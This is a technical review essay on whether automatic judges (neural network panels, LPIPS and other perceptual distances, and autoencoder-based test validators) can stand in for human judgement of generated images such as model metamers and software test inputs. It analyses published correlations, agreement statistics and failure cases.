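The rank correlation between the stage averages is 1, but people reject 43 of the 150 metamers the panel accepts (29%). At the late stage, they reject nine of the ten it accepts. Cohen's kappa is 0.43 over all 300 metamers and zero within each stage. If the panel had accepted exactly the metamers that people recognise, kappa would be 1 and the rank correlation would still be 1.

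People agree about which individual metamers are easy or hard to recognise, so a judge could try to predict this. In a separate experiment with 40 participants, Feather and colleagues used only four conditions, which gave each image about ten answers per condition. Wherever recognition was above chance, one half of the participants found the same metamers easy or hard as the other half. The published comparison with other networks reports only stage averages, but the human answers and the metamers are public, so researchers could begin an image-by-image comparison without recruiting anyone.

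Pooling metamers from early and late stages can also produce a high correlation between a judge network and people, even if the judge is poor at the stages in between. Almost any competent judge will recognise early-stage metamers, because they look much like their originals, and almost any judge will fail to recognise late-stage metamers of standard networks, because they look like noise.

The same paper shows how pooling can mislead. Across 26 image networks, resistance to adversarial changes correlated at 0.73 with people's recognition of final-stage metamers. Most of this correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In another set of 25 networks, all trained this way, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. The authors concluded that resistance itself does not make metamers recognisable.

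A judge that could tell only three or four levels of recognisability apart could reach the reported correlations of 0.86 and 0.94. Suppose the stages are divided into k equal groups by how well people recognise their metamers, and a judge puts every stage in the right group but orders the stages within each group at random. With many stages, the judge's expected rank correlation with people is 1 − 1/k², which is 0.75 for two groups, 0.89 for three and 0.94 for four.

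This also makes it hard to compare other networks with the study's predictors that are easier to obtain. Accuracy on corrupted photographs and on unusual images such as line drawings did not predict recognition, with correlations of −0.16 and −0.17. Similarity to recordings from monkey visual cortex had a correlation with recognition of at most 0.45, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. These comparisons used only one stage from each network, so the full contrast between early and late stages could not raise their correlations.

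Two comparisons give better evidence that the networks' average measures more than depth. The first was between two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally resistant to adversarial changes. One blurs its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's first visual area. People recognised the blurring version's metamers much better, and other networks also did better on them, chiefly at intermediate stages. In the second comparison, other networks did better on metamers from adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 than on those from the standard version. Depth cannot explain these differences, because each comparison used the same stages of closely related networks.

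Other networks can therefore help to rank versions of a network, at least when the differences are large. A rank correlation does not show that the scores are equal. The order of the stages could be the same even if the networks recognised 20% of the metamers wherever people recognised 50%, so researchers who want a cut-off need some human answers to set it. They could reasonably drop the versions with the lowest averages and test the rest on people. But the correlation does not justify accepting a particular image because 20 of 28 networks named it correctly.

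### Metamers matched to several networks

If one network's peculiarities make its metamers unrecognisable, matching several networks at once should help, because the metamer then has to preserve the features each of them relies on. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their program cycles through the networks, taking ten steps to reduce the mismatch with each before moving to the next, for 40,000 steps in total. They matched stages at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

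The authors used four main sets of three or four networks. One contained convolutional networks, which analyse images starting from small neighbouring patches. Another contained transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The other two contained robust versions of these designs, trained to cope with altered images. The authors judge that late-stage metamers from the convolutional set and the robust sets are recognisable, while those from single networks quickly become unrecognisable.

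They measure recognisability as the share of metamers that another network puts in the same class as the generating model does, so no human judges are involved. Of their 31 networks, they usually used all those that had not helped to make the metamers, which gave about 25 accuracy scores. They cite the earlier study as having found other models "just as well suited" as humans for evaluating metamers, but a correlation between stage averages cannot support a claim that strong.

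By this measure, late-stage metamers scored 0.419 on average, whereas in most previous experiments they had usually scored below 0.2. Early-stage and middle-stage metamers averaged 0.477 and 0.547. Scores varied widely at all three stages, with reported spreads of 0.22 to 0.25.

Other networks gave the right class for early-stage metamers less than half the time. This is surprisingly low, since Lukas and colleagues write that all their sets produced recognisable metamers at this stage, and people in the earlier study could fully recognise the early-stage metamers of most networks. Similarly, the robust transformers' metamers look natural to the authors but score poorly with other networks. The authors acknowledge that small changes in an image can make networks misclassify it even when people can still identify it easily.

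If their impression of the images is right, the panel gives many false negatives. The collection of 31 networks includes two untrained ones with random weights. If these were among the judges, they would have lowered the averages by a few percentage points, which is too little to explain why metamers that look recognisable score below one half.

The panel may also produce more false positives than before. The networks in the generating set cannot act as judges, because the optimisation has already made the metamer match them. One side experiment, which limited how much each pixel could change, did include them and averaged over all 31 networks. If four generating networks always accept the metamers and the other 27 accept 42% of them, including the four raises the average from 42% to 49%.

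Excluding the generating networks does not fully solve the problem. When a metamer matches only one network and an unrelated network classifies it correctly, a likely reason is that the picture shows the object. When it matches four networks, a fifth of similar design may classify it correctly because of a feature that all five use and people do not. Optimising the metamer to match the four networks favours such shared features, even though the fifth network was not used.

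In a further experiment, Lukas and colleagues drew 100 random sets of two to ten networks from their collection and matched them at the middle stage. The remaining networks classified the resulting images correctly 75% of the time on average. The collection contains both standard and robust versions of several designs, so a judging network could easily be very similar to one in the generating set. The high score could come from clearer pictures, from this similarity, or from both.

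The correlation that Feather and colleagues found cannot settle this because they measured it on metamers matched to one network at a time. Researchers would have to measure it again on metamers matched to several networks at once. Cost need not be an obstacle. Participants in the first image study earned up to $0.50 for the screening test and $6.50 for the main experiment. At those rates, 20 usable participants would cost about $180 before platform fees, including payments to people later excluded.

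An experiment could show late-stage metamers of single networks and of several networks to people and to networks not used to make them. If human and network accuracy are both higher for the several-network metamers, by about the same amount, the optimisation has made the pictures clearer and networks are still useful stand-ins for human judges. If only network accuracy is higher, the optimisation has produced features that networks share and people do not use.

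## Images matched to a network's representation: a perceptual distance in place of a survey

Asking people to name a metamer works only if the original belongs to a class on a short list. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) wanted a test that needs no class labels and is practical to run on many networks. They asked people which of two pictures a generated image resembles more, then used LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to make the same choice. They call LPIPS a reliable proxy for human judgement. Their figures support using it to tell very good networks from very bad ones, but not to make much finer comparisons.

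### A share of images instead of a class label

The images are metamers in all but name: the researchers start from noise and match a photograph's activations, usually at the layer just before the output. Call the photograph t (the target), the starting noise s and the finished image r, and let d(a, b) be how different two images look to a person. Then

alignment = (number of images r with d(r, t) < d(r, s)) / (number of images r).

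If 60 of 100 finished images look more like their photographs than like the noise they started from, alignment is 60%. Nobody can measure the perceptual distance d directly, but a person's choice of the closer picture shows which distance is smaller.

This requirement is weaker than recognisability. A smear in the colours of a dog photograph looks more like the photograph than like static, so it passes even if nobody could name it. The authors describe their method as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

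The test also works for targets that have no class. When the researchers used random noise as the target, people had to match the finished image to one of two patterns of static. They chose the target 61% to 69% of the time for one adversarially trained network, DenseNet121, but 0.4% of the time for another, VGG16.

### The survey, and how LPIPS took it

In the two-choice task, a worker sees the finished image and picks whether the target or the starting noise is closer to it. In the matching task, the worker matches each finished image to one of three photographs. Three random ImageNet photographs are often easy to tell apart, so the researchers also built a hard version that groups one photograph with the two that people in an earlier study had judged most similar to it.

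The researchers recruited English-speaking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had completed at least 95% of their previous tasks. Each survey had 100 images plus attention checks, paid $7.50, and was completed by three workers. The researchers had estimated that it would take 30 minutes, but most workers took less than 20. In an attention check, the query image was an exact copy of one of the answers, and every worker passed. Such checks detect inattentive workers, but they do not measure how carefully someone compares two images that both differ from the query.

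Guessing would give 50% in the two-choice task, but scores can fall to zero because workers consistently pick the static when the finished image looks like static. The usual correction for guessing therefore makes no sense for this task. In the matching task, all the answers are photographs, so a worker who sees only static has to guess and is right 33% of the time.

LPIPS runs two images through a trained network and adds up the differences between their activations at several layers. For the two-choice task, the researchers chose the answer with the smaller LPIPS distance from the finished image. For the matching task, they chose the nearest of the three photographs. They averaged the scores from four versions of LPIPS. Two versions used AlexNet and VGG16 as trained on ImageNet, and two used the same networks after LPIPS's developers had tuned them to human judgements.

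### How closely LPIPS followed people

The table gives the percentage of correct matches for the adversarially trained ("robust") networks. The ± figures are the spread between workers for the human results and between the four versions for the LPIPS results.

| Robust network | People, two-choice | LPIPS, two-choice | People, matching | LPIPS, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet121 | 98.7 ± 0.2 | 91.8 ± 8.2 | 97.6 ± 2.1 | 91.9 ± 6.1 |
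| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 96.0 ± 2.6 | 87.3 ± 9.5 | 97.5 ± 1.8 | 88.1 ± 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 InceptionV3 | 82.0 ± 8.4 | 54.1 ± 19.2 | 84.5 ± 6.3 | 74.9 ± 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG16 | 38.8 ± 7.6 | 4.0 ± 3.9 | 55.4 ± 5.6 | 46.1 ± 3.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | 99.5 ± 0.0 | 53.6 ± 20.6 | 99.5 ± 0.7 | 71.2 ± 9.9 |
| ImageNet VGG16 | 95.5 ± 2.1 | 59.4 ± 21.5 | 91.8 ± 5.2 | 70.3 ± 9.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet18 | 93.2 ± 6.0 | 53.4 ± 20.2 | 96.0 ± 3.6 | 65.3 ± 10.6 |

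The seven standard networks had two-choice scores of 0% to 10% with human judges and 0% to about 1% with LPIPS. LPIPS therefore separates robust from standard networks, as people do. It also ranks the four robust CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as people do in both tasks.

It does not keep the human order for the robust ImageNet networks. In the two-choice task, ResNet50 comes first with people and VGG16 comes first with LPIPS. This alone would be weak evidence against LPIPS, because the human scores lie within about six points of one another and their order changes with the task. ResNet18 beat VGG16 by 96% to 92% in the ordinary matching task, but lost by 88% to 91% in the hard version. (The paper states that the order stays the same.)

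The gap between the human and LPIPS scores is more serious. People matched 99.5% of ResNet50's images to the target, while the LPIPS average was 53.6%. So on average, at least 46 of every 100 images are false negatives for this task. A single cut-off also does not work for both datasets, because the ImageNet ResNet50 and the CIFAR-10 InceptionV3 have almost equal LPIPS scores, although people matched nearly all of ResNet50's images and only 82% of InceptionV3's.

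Pooling all the networks hides these problems, as it can with metamers. The rank correlation between people and LPIPS, calculated from the published two-choice averages, is 0.84 across all 14 networks but 0.57 across the seven robust ones. A measure that only distinguished robust networks from standard ones would be expected to reach about 0.75 across the 14.

The result also depends heavily on the version of LPIPS. A spread of 21 points around 54% would arise, for example, if two versions gave 33% and two gave 74%. A researcher who used only one version could conclude either that most of the network's images look like their targets or that most do not.

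How LPIPS was developed may explain part of the gap. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them about which of two damaged copies of an image patch is closer to the original. The damage included blur, noise, compression and the typical flaws of image-processing networks. They chose patches of 64 by 64 pixels partly to keep people's attention on low-level detail rather than the meaning of the scene. Nanda and colleagues instead compare a picture built out of static with a whole photograph and with pure noise.

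Leftover speckle from the starting noise could pull the LPIPS answer towards the noise, while people ignore the speckle once they see a dog. This cannot be the whole explanation, because LPIPS matched only 71% of ResNet50's images (57% after correcting for guessing) in the matching task, where noise is not one of the possible answers.

### Conclusions that rest on LPIPS alone

Nanda and colleagues then compared training methods without further surveys. They conclude that alignment is favoured by residual connections (shortcuts that carry activations past some layers), adversarial changes to the training images, and a training goal that makes the network represent altered copies of a picture alike. They also single out VGG16, which scores near zero on LPIPS for CIFAR-10 despite robust training. It is also the worst of the four robust networks when people judge the images, but they accept 39%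 of them, so it does much better than its LPIPS score suggests.

Some of the other comparisons are weaker. The researchers call ordinary data augmentation, such as flipping and recolouring the training pictures, crucial for a robust ResNet18. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average score from 30% to 77%, a large gain compared with the spread between versions of LPIPS. On ImageNet it raised the average from about 1% to 13%, but that result comes from a single version. The spread around the 13% is 22.5 points and scores cannot be negative, so one of the four versions must have scored 52% and the other three zero.

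### Three losses and three verdicts on one network

The search for a matching image minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the image still is from what the researchers want. Theirs has the form

‖g(t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(t)‖ + λR(x),

where x is the current image, g(x) is the list of activations it produces, R is an extra penalty (the regulariser) and λ sets its weight. The fraction is the same mismatch that Feather and colleagues minimised. Nanda and colleagues compare three choices for the rest.

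With no regulariser, R is zero and only the activations matter. A human-leaning regulariser favours images that look natural, for instance by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For their main results, the researchers used a related constraint that requires the activations to match even after small changes to the image's colour, size and angle. The adversarial regulariser, R(x) = −LPIPS(x, t), favours images that look different from the target while keeping its activations. The table gives average alignment in per cent, measured with LPIPS in every column.

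| Network | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet121, robust | 83 | 86 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, robust | 63 | 79 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG16, robust | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, standard | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, robust | 51 | 46 | 14 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, standard | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Each row uses the same network throughout. Many images produce nearly the same activations as a given photograph, and the loss determines which of them the search finds. The human-leaning loss steers the search towards images that look like pictures, so a good result shows that some matching images look right. The adversarial loss steers it towards the worst case, where a bad result shows that at least one matching image looks wrong. The same network can therefore get a good result under the human-leaning loss and a bad one under the adversarial loss.

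The researchers say this is the main reason earlier studies disagreed about whether the later layers of standard networks respond to images as people do. Studies that used regularisers favouring natural-looking images found evidence that they do, while an early study of metamers by Feather and colleagues, which used no regulariser, found that they do not. The researchers recommend comparing networks without a regulariser, because the human-leaning loss biases the result towards agreement with people, and nearly every network fails when the adversarial loss is used.

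The recommendation is sensible, but people saw only images made without a regulariser, so the columns for the other two losses were not checked against human scores. For the standard ImageNet ResNet50, the human-leaning average of 16% across four versions of LPIPS has a spread of 26 points. One version must therefore have given at least 59%, and the other three close to zero. Either figure could be nearer to what people would answer.

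Even without a regulariser, the LPIPS scores are unstable. The robust CIFAR-10 ResNet18 scores 63% here and 87% in the comparison with people, although the type of network, the loss and the perceptual metric are nominally the same. This makes differences of 20 points between networks hard to interpret.

### When the distance is also the target

Under the adversarial loss, LPIPS is used both to guide the search and to evaluate the result. A model shouldn't be used to evaluate images it generated for the same reason. Unless LPIPS is still accurate for the particular images the search found, a score near zero doesn't show that people would see a different picture.

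This may be wrong, because an LPIPS distance can be thought of as the difference that people see plus an error, and a search for large distances will increase whichever is easier to increase. Suppose LPIPS greatly overstates the difference for one in 100 of the images that match a photograph's activations. In a random sample of these images, 1% of the verdicts would be wrong, but a search that maximises LPIPS could end on an image with an overstated difference every time.

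Experiments on LPIPS show that such errors are easy to find. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used the same kind of question, which of two images is closer to a reference, and searched for tiny changes that reverse the metric's answer. A "one-pixel" attack reversed the answer from LPIPS with AlexNet in 82% of samples.

The researchers may have tried to limit the circularity by using only three of the four versions of LPIPS, leaving out the one that the search used. One of their adversarial scores is 0.33% with a spread of 0.47, which three whole percentages (0, 0 and 1) would give but four would not. The remaining three versions would still include a closely related one built on the same network.

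Their verdict could still be right. In the examples they print, the adversarial images from a robust ResNet50 look nothing like their targets, and a different starting noise also gave scores below 5% for every network. But they did not test these images with the survey form they already had. If workers had still matched many of them to the target, the near-zero scores would reflect errors in LPIPS and not the behaviour of the networks.

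Maximum differentiation competition is a method for finding errors in a perceptual distance. As *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes it, a program starts from a noisy copy of a photograph and searches for two images that the distance rates as about equally far from the original, although a person can see that one is clearly closer. The search needs a second measure to make the two images differ, so a person still has to decide which measure is wrong.

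### Newer distances on optimised images

Perceptual distances agree better with human judgement on images that nobody has optimised against them. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) used LPIPS to order sets of generated pictures of objects by their similarity to one picture in the set, and then collected human comparisons. The LPIPS and human orders had a rank correlation of 0.73.

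Such a result does not carry over to optimised images. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) describes an experiment by Berardino and colleagues with several vision models that fitted a set of human quality ratings equally well. For each model, the researchers calculated the changes to an image that it predicted would be most and least noticeable. These changes differed greatly between models, as did people's judgements of their severity, so the fit to the ratings had not shown which model would fail.

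Distances from newer networks can fail completely when an attack slightly alters an image. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested such distances against human choices about which of two images is closer to a reference. A distance computed from DINO, a network trained without labels, matched 90.2% of the choices. After an attack that changed each pixel of the reference by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, it matched 1.1%. A distance from one version of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, fell from 85.1% to 0%. The scores after the attack are based on the assumption that people would still make the same choices, which is reasonable for changes this small.

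Adversarial training also raised the CLIP distance's score, to about 91% on the unaltered images and to between 72% and 79% under attack. But one of these improved distances still dropped from 74% to 20% on the patches that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. *LipSim* (2023) describes a distance with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. The guarantee does not cover an image that a search has built from noise, because such an image differs from every photograph by far more than a small change.

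Croce and colleagues also built images from scratch by starting with a plain grey picture and increasing its similarity to a photograph, as measured by CLIP. The standard network produced what they describe as adversarial noise, while the robust network produced a picture with the right content. Judging only by the researchers' own inspection, the standard distance therefore gives false positives on images optimised to minimise it.

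The same problem appears in scores that rate the quality of one image without a reference. In *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (2026), people compared underwater photographs with edited versions. After 20 rounds of stronger colour, sharpening and contrast, the edited photographs received 1% of votes but always scored higher on UCIQE, a quality score for underwater images. The study also attacked five learned quality scores. In every scene, ten optimisation steps were enough to make the raw photograph score higher on each of them than the enhancement people liked best. *HoOPOE* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in holographic displays, where images optimised for a metric of visible differences had high predicted quality but could be visibly degraded.

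*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared three perceptual distances, LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim, on textures generated to match the statistics of an original. It assumed that two pieces of one real texture look more alike than a real piece and a generated one. DreamSim, a newer distance trained on human choices, agreed with this assumption most consistently. The test needs no survey because the right answer is fixed in advance, but it does not show how people would judge the generated textures.

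*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested people directly. Participants looked at a photograph, waited five seconds and then saw, for a fifth of a second, either the same photograph or a new scene that an image generator had drawn from a network's representation of it. They took 29% of the new scenes for the original when the scenes were generated using the places where they themselves had looked. They answered "same" more often when the DreamSim distance was small. But a regression that selected the best predictors from a set of many image features that included DreamSim distance explained only 3.9% of the variation in the answers. Single yes-or-no answers from memory are noisy, so even a good predictor would leave much unexplained. The result supports using DreamSim to compare large groups of generated scenes, but gives little reason to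 trust it with a single one.

Some researchers have nevertheless evaluated their images without human participants. Lukas and colleagues used nine image metrics, including LPIPS, for their metamers. *SCOOTER* found that many papers on images altered to fool classifiers either did not evaluate image quality or used only automatic metrics. In its own study, 346 participants viewed images from six such attacks, and none of the attacks produced images that passed as unmodified.

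## Generated software tests: reconstruction-based validators against 220 crowd workers

LPIPS and its successors compare a generated image with one original. Software testers have often used a different kind of automatic validator, which checks whether an image resembles the classifier's training data as a whole. Riccio and Tonella compared two of these validators with human answers about the same images and reported 78% agreement. A program that accepted every image would have scored 88% by the same measure.

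### Why an invalid test tells the tester nothing

Developers usually test an image classifier on labelled photographs kept out of its training. These photographs come from the same collection as the training data, so they may not cover the conditions the classifier will meet in use, and collecting and labelling more is expensive. A test generator is a program that makes new test images. It starts from a seed, an image the classifier labels correctly, and alters it until the classifier's answer changes, then reports an error. This approach relies on the seed's label still applying to the altered image, so nobody has to label it again.

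The reported error is real only if the image still shows something the classifier should handle and matches what the seed showed. Ordinary software often checks its inputs, as when a square-root function refuses a negative number, but a digit classifier accepts any image of the right size and always returns a digit. If the generator has turned a "5" into a grey smear and the classifier answers "3", that isn't an error, because the smear has no correct answer. A tester who counts it as one underrates the classifier and may then spend time looking for a fault that no real image would trigger.

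The smear is invalid under the definition Riccio and Tonella use, because nobody could confidently label it as a digit. Other researchers had built programs to filter out such images, but had not checked how well the results matched human judgement.

### Two thresholds on the same kind of network

Both validators in the study, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into the means and variances of a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from numbers drawn using those means and variances. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the image and its rebuilt copy, and keeps the distributions the encoder describes close to a standard bell curve. Because the list is much shorter than the image, the networks have to learn regularities in the training images instead of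 copying pixels. They should then rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The researchers trained both validators on the same images as the classifier under test.

Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV) has a decoder that returns a mean and a spread for every pixel instead of a single value. Its fidelity score falls as the reconstruction error or the spread grows, so a high score suggests a familiar image. To set the threshold, the tester needs a second dataset made up of anomalies, which are images from outside the classifier's task. The tester scores both datasets, tries many thresholds and keeps the one that separates them best.

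The study used pictures of clothing as anomalies for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It used animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from photographs, and celebrity faces for ImageNet.

SelfOracle needs no anomalies. Its developers built it to detect unfamiliar scenes in self-driving. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors of the training images. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, a, and the threshold t is the error for which

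P(E > t) = a,

where E is the reconstruction error of a normal image according to the fitted curve. Riccio and Tonella set a to 0.0001, so SelfOracle should reject about one normal image in 10,000. Neither threshold depends on anyone's judgement of generated images.

### What the workers saw

The study used five generators, which change images in different ways:

- DeepXplore covers part of the image with random pixels, alters random squares, or brightens or darkens the whole image.
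- DLFuzz adds faint noise.
- Sinvad changes one number in the input of a generative network, which then draws a new image.
- Feature Perturbations changes the output of such a network's first layers.
- DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves the points that control the lines.

Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all from the digit "5". Four of them also produced 20 each for ImageNet, all from "pizza", bringing the total to 1,080 images. The researchers left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because they found no good way to represent complex photographs as line drawings.

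The researchers divided the images among 110 surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two workers with approval ratings above 95% answered each survey. Every survey mixed images from all the generators and included one very easy image to check attention. For the digits, workers chose one of the ten digits or said that the image showed none. For ImageNet, they chose among "pizza", the classifier's label, another real-world object and no real-world objects.

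An image counted as valid if both workers gave it a class and as invalid if both declined to. This rule is more lenient than the definition, which requires a confident label, because an image would still count as valid if one worker answered "3" and the other "5". The researchers dropped the 166 images on which the two workers disagreed about validity, 134 of them house numbers, so the remaining images were the easier cases.

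### What the 78% contains

The 78% is the average of six accuracies, one for each validator on each dataset, and each accuracy is an average over generators. The table instead adds up the published counts for the 914 remaining images. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for DAIV and the second for SelfOracle.

| Dataset | Images | People rejected | Invalid images caught | Valid images rejected | Validators' accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything |
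|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 478 | 19 | 0 / 0 | 138 / 60 | 67% / 83% | 96% |
| SVHN | 366 | 70 | 40 / 29 | 78 / 47 | 70% / 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 70 | 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 91% / 91% | 91% |
| All | 914 | 95 | 40 / 29 | 216 / 107 | 70% / 81% | 90% |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the two validators caught none of the 25 invalid images. People had accepted every MNIST image the validators rejected, so Cohen's kappa is slightly below zero for both. Catching many invalid images while rejecting few valid ones could have made the validators worth using even if they did worse than the accept-everything rule.

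A different threshold would not have solved this on MNIST. Each validator gives an image a single score, and both scored all 19 invalid images as more familiar than any image they rejected. A threshold strict enough to reject even one of the 19 would therefore still reject the 138 valid images that DAIV rejected, or the 60 that SelfOracle rejected. However, 18 of the 19 came from DeepXplore, so the result is weak evidence about invalid digits from other generators.

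Agreement with people was higher on SVHN, with a kappa of 0.24 for DAIV and 0.25 for SelfOracle, but almost all of it came from one generator, DeepJanus. People rejected 30 of its 76 images, a larger share than for any other generator's house numbers. DAIV rejected all 76 and SelfOracle rejected 75, including all 46 that people could read. The validators had detected DeepJanus's style but could not tell its readable images from its unreadable ones.

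On the other 290 house numbers, SelfOracle rejected one valid image and none of the 40 invalid ones. DAIV rejected ten of the 40, and all ten were made by DeepXplore. It rejected 63% of DeepXplore's invalid images but also 60% of its valid ones, so rejecting that generator's images at random would have worked about as well.

The study also used a significance test to decide whether a validator matched people, but the test compares only how many images each called valid. Like the stage averages for metamers, it does not show whether they agreed on individual images. A validator that rejected six images that people called valid and accepted six that they called invalid would pass, because its totals would be the same as theirs.

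### Familiar features and unfamiliar styles

The ImageNet failures show how an autoencoder can accurately rebuild a meaningless picture. People rejected four of the ten Sinvad images on which they agreed, and Riccio and Tonella describe such images as incoherent patches of unrelated elements. The edges, textures and colours in these patches are common in ImageNet. An autoencoder that rebuilds photographs from 1,000 classes has to learn so many of these small features that it can rebuild almost any picture from them, whether or not the parts form an object.

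DAIV's autoencoder rebuilt many of the celebrity faces used as anomalies about as well as it rebuilt ImageNet photographs, so no threshold separated the two sets well. Better anomalies might have helped DAIV, but SelfOracle, which uses no anomalies, accepted the same images.

On MNIST, DeepXplore's lighting change sometimes left an image almost completely black or white. The training digits have black backgrounds, so an almost black image should be easy for the validators to reconstruct even though it shows no digit. This could explain some of the 18 invalid DeepXplore images that both validators accepted.

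The false negatives came from legible digits in an unfamiliar style. SVHN consists of colour photographs, but DeepJanus drew its house numbers in black and white, and people could still read most of them. On MNIST, slight background noise caused errors because the training images have none. DAIV rejected 59 of 99 valid DLFuzz images, while SelfOracle accepted all 99. Both validators rejected most of DeepXplore's valid digits.

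Riccio and Tonella suggest adding slightly noisy images to the validators' training data and giving the validators information about meaning, possibly collected from people. The noisy images should help with grey backgrounds. They would not help with the incoherent ImageNet pictures, because training on noise makes a validator accept more images, and these two validators already accepted all of those pictures.

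### Valid images that lost their label

Even a perfect validity filter would accept clear digits that no longer match the seed's label, and neither DAIV nor SelfOracle can detect this mismatch. The table shows the percentage of valid images that people still gave the seed's label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92 | 79 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 99 | 50 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 58 | 9 | 83 |
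| Feature Perturbations | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 93 | 9 | – |

On SVHN, only 38% of valid images kept their label on average, so about 182 of the 296 valid house numbers had lost the label "5". People rejected only 70 images as invalid, which makes lost labels much more common than invalid images. The same was true on MNIST, where about 97 valid digits had lost their label and 19 images were invalid.

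People judged 90% of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9% still looked like the original "5" to them. Small changes to a generative network's input can turn one convincing digit into another that still looks like the training data. When the digit has changed, the classifier may have read the new one correctly or made a different error from the one reported, and the percentages don't distinguish these cases.

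### A larger benchmark without automatic validators

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three kinds of generative network as sources of test images. They recruited 364 participants and had two judge each image, using much the same answer options and attention checks as in the earlier study. The researchers decided against automatic validators, arguing that these only compare an image with the training data and ignore its label.

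The three kinds were variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. For each seed, a search program kept a population of 25 variants of the network's input, combined and mutated the best ones, and stopped at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds. Its score for an image x was

fitness(x) = s(expected) − max s(other),

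where s is the classifier's confidence in a class and the maximum is over all the other classes. A negative score means that the classifier has changed its answer. The score contains nothing that rewards an image for remaining legible, although the researchers kept the network's inputs within the range they had observed for it.

The table sums the published counts across all three network types and two mutation sizes. "Confirmed" means people called the image valid and gave it the seed's label.

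| Task | Reported errors | Both people called it valid | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 338 | 203 (60%) | 103 (30%) |
| SVHN | 379 | 132 (35%) | 54 (14%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 351 | 173 (49%) | 84 (24%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 371 | 320 (86%) | 149 (40%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 380 | 349 (92%) | 244 (64%) |
| All | 1,819 | 1,177 (65%) | 634 (35%) |

These validity percentages are not directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's. Maryam and colleagues divided by all reported errors, which gives lower percentages than dividing by only the images on which workers agreed, as Riccio and Tonella did. Dividing by all reported errors reduces the earlier study's figure for SVHN from 81% to 59%, which is still well above the 35% here.

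The number of reported errors is a poor guide to which generator is useful. With small mutations on MNIST, the diffusion model found 44 errors, of which people confirmed six, while the GAN found eight, of which people confirmed five. The diffusion model did much better on complex images. With small mutations of pizza images, people confirmed 65 of its 71 errors.

Maryam and colleagues also conclude that larger mutations speed up the search without clear harm to validity or labels, but their counts only partly support this. On SVHN, larger mutations raised the number of reported errors from 135 to 244, while confirmed errors stayed at 27. Across all tasks, the share of reported errors that were confirmed fell from 38% to 33%. Larger mutations still produced more confirmed errors in total, so they may suit a tester who has people to check the results.

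### A validator fitted to human labels

The validators can also learn from human answers. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, built one that compares each changed image with its original on 13 measures, including pixel differences, texture, and the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder. A small classifier learns from labelled pairs which combinations of measures indicate a valid change. It then labels the pairs it can classify with high confidence, and a person labels a few of the others. The program retrains the classifier and repeats these steps until no unlabelled pairs remain.

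The researchers tested it on two sets of images. The first came from a company that inspects power lines and wanted to add snow, rain and fog to its photographs. Two trained labellers rejected distorted images, with a kappa of 0.69, and company experts then rejected any image in which a defect had appeared or disappeared. The resulting set had 6,493 pairs, 54% of them valid. The second set had 1,574 pairs based on CIFAR-10, 81% of them valid. Crowd workers saw each image for at most 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. A pair was valid if the answer stayed the same, so this set tests label preservation.

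The validator reached 96% accuracy after people had labelled 19.5% of the power-line pairs, but on CIFAR-10 it needed labels for 48.8%. These accuracies include the pairs that people labelled, which automatically count as correct because the study used its stored labels in place of a live person. On the remaining pairs, the validator was right about 95% of the time for the power lines and 92% for CIFAR-10. Both figures are clearly higher than the shares of valid pairs, so the validator, unlike DAIV and SelfOracle, seems to do better than accepting every pair.

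The same study also tests reconstruction error more fairly, by using human labels to choose its best threshold. If the reported gains are percentage points, they imply an average accuracy of about 74% for this method over both sets, compared with 67% for accepting everything. Reconstruction error therefore carries some information about validity here, though much less than the 13 measures together. The training and test pairs came from the same transformations, so the results do not show how well the validator would work on a generator not used in training.

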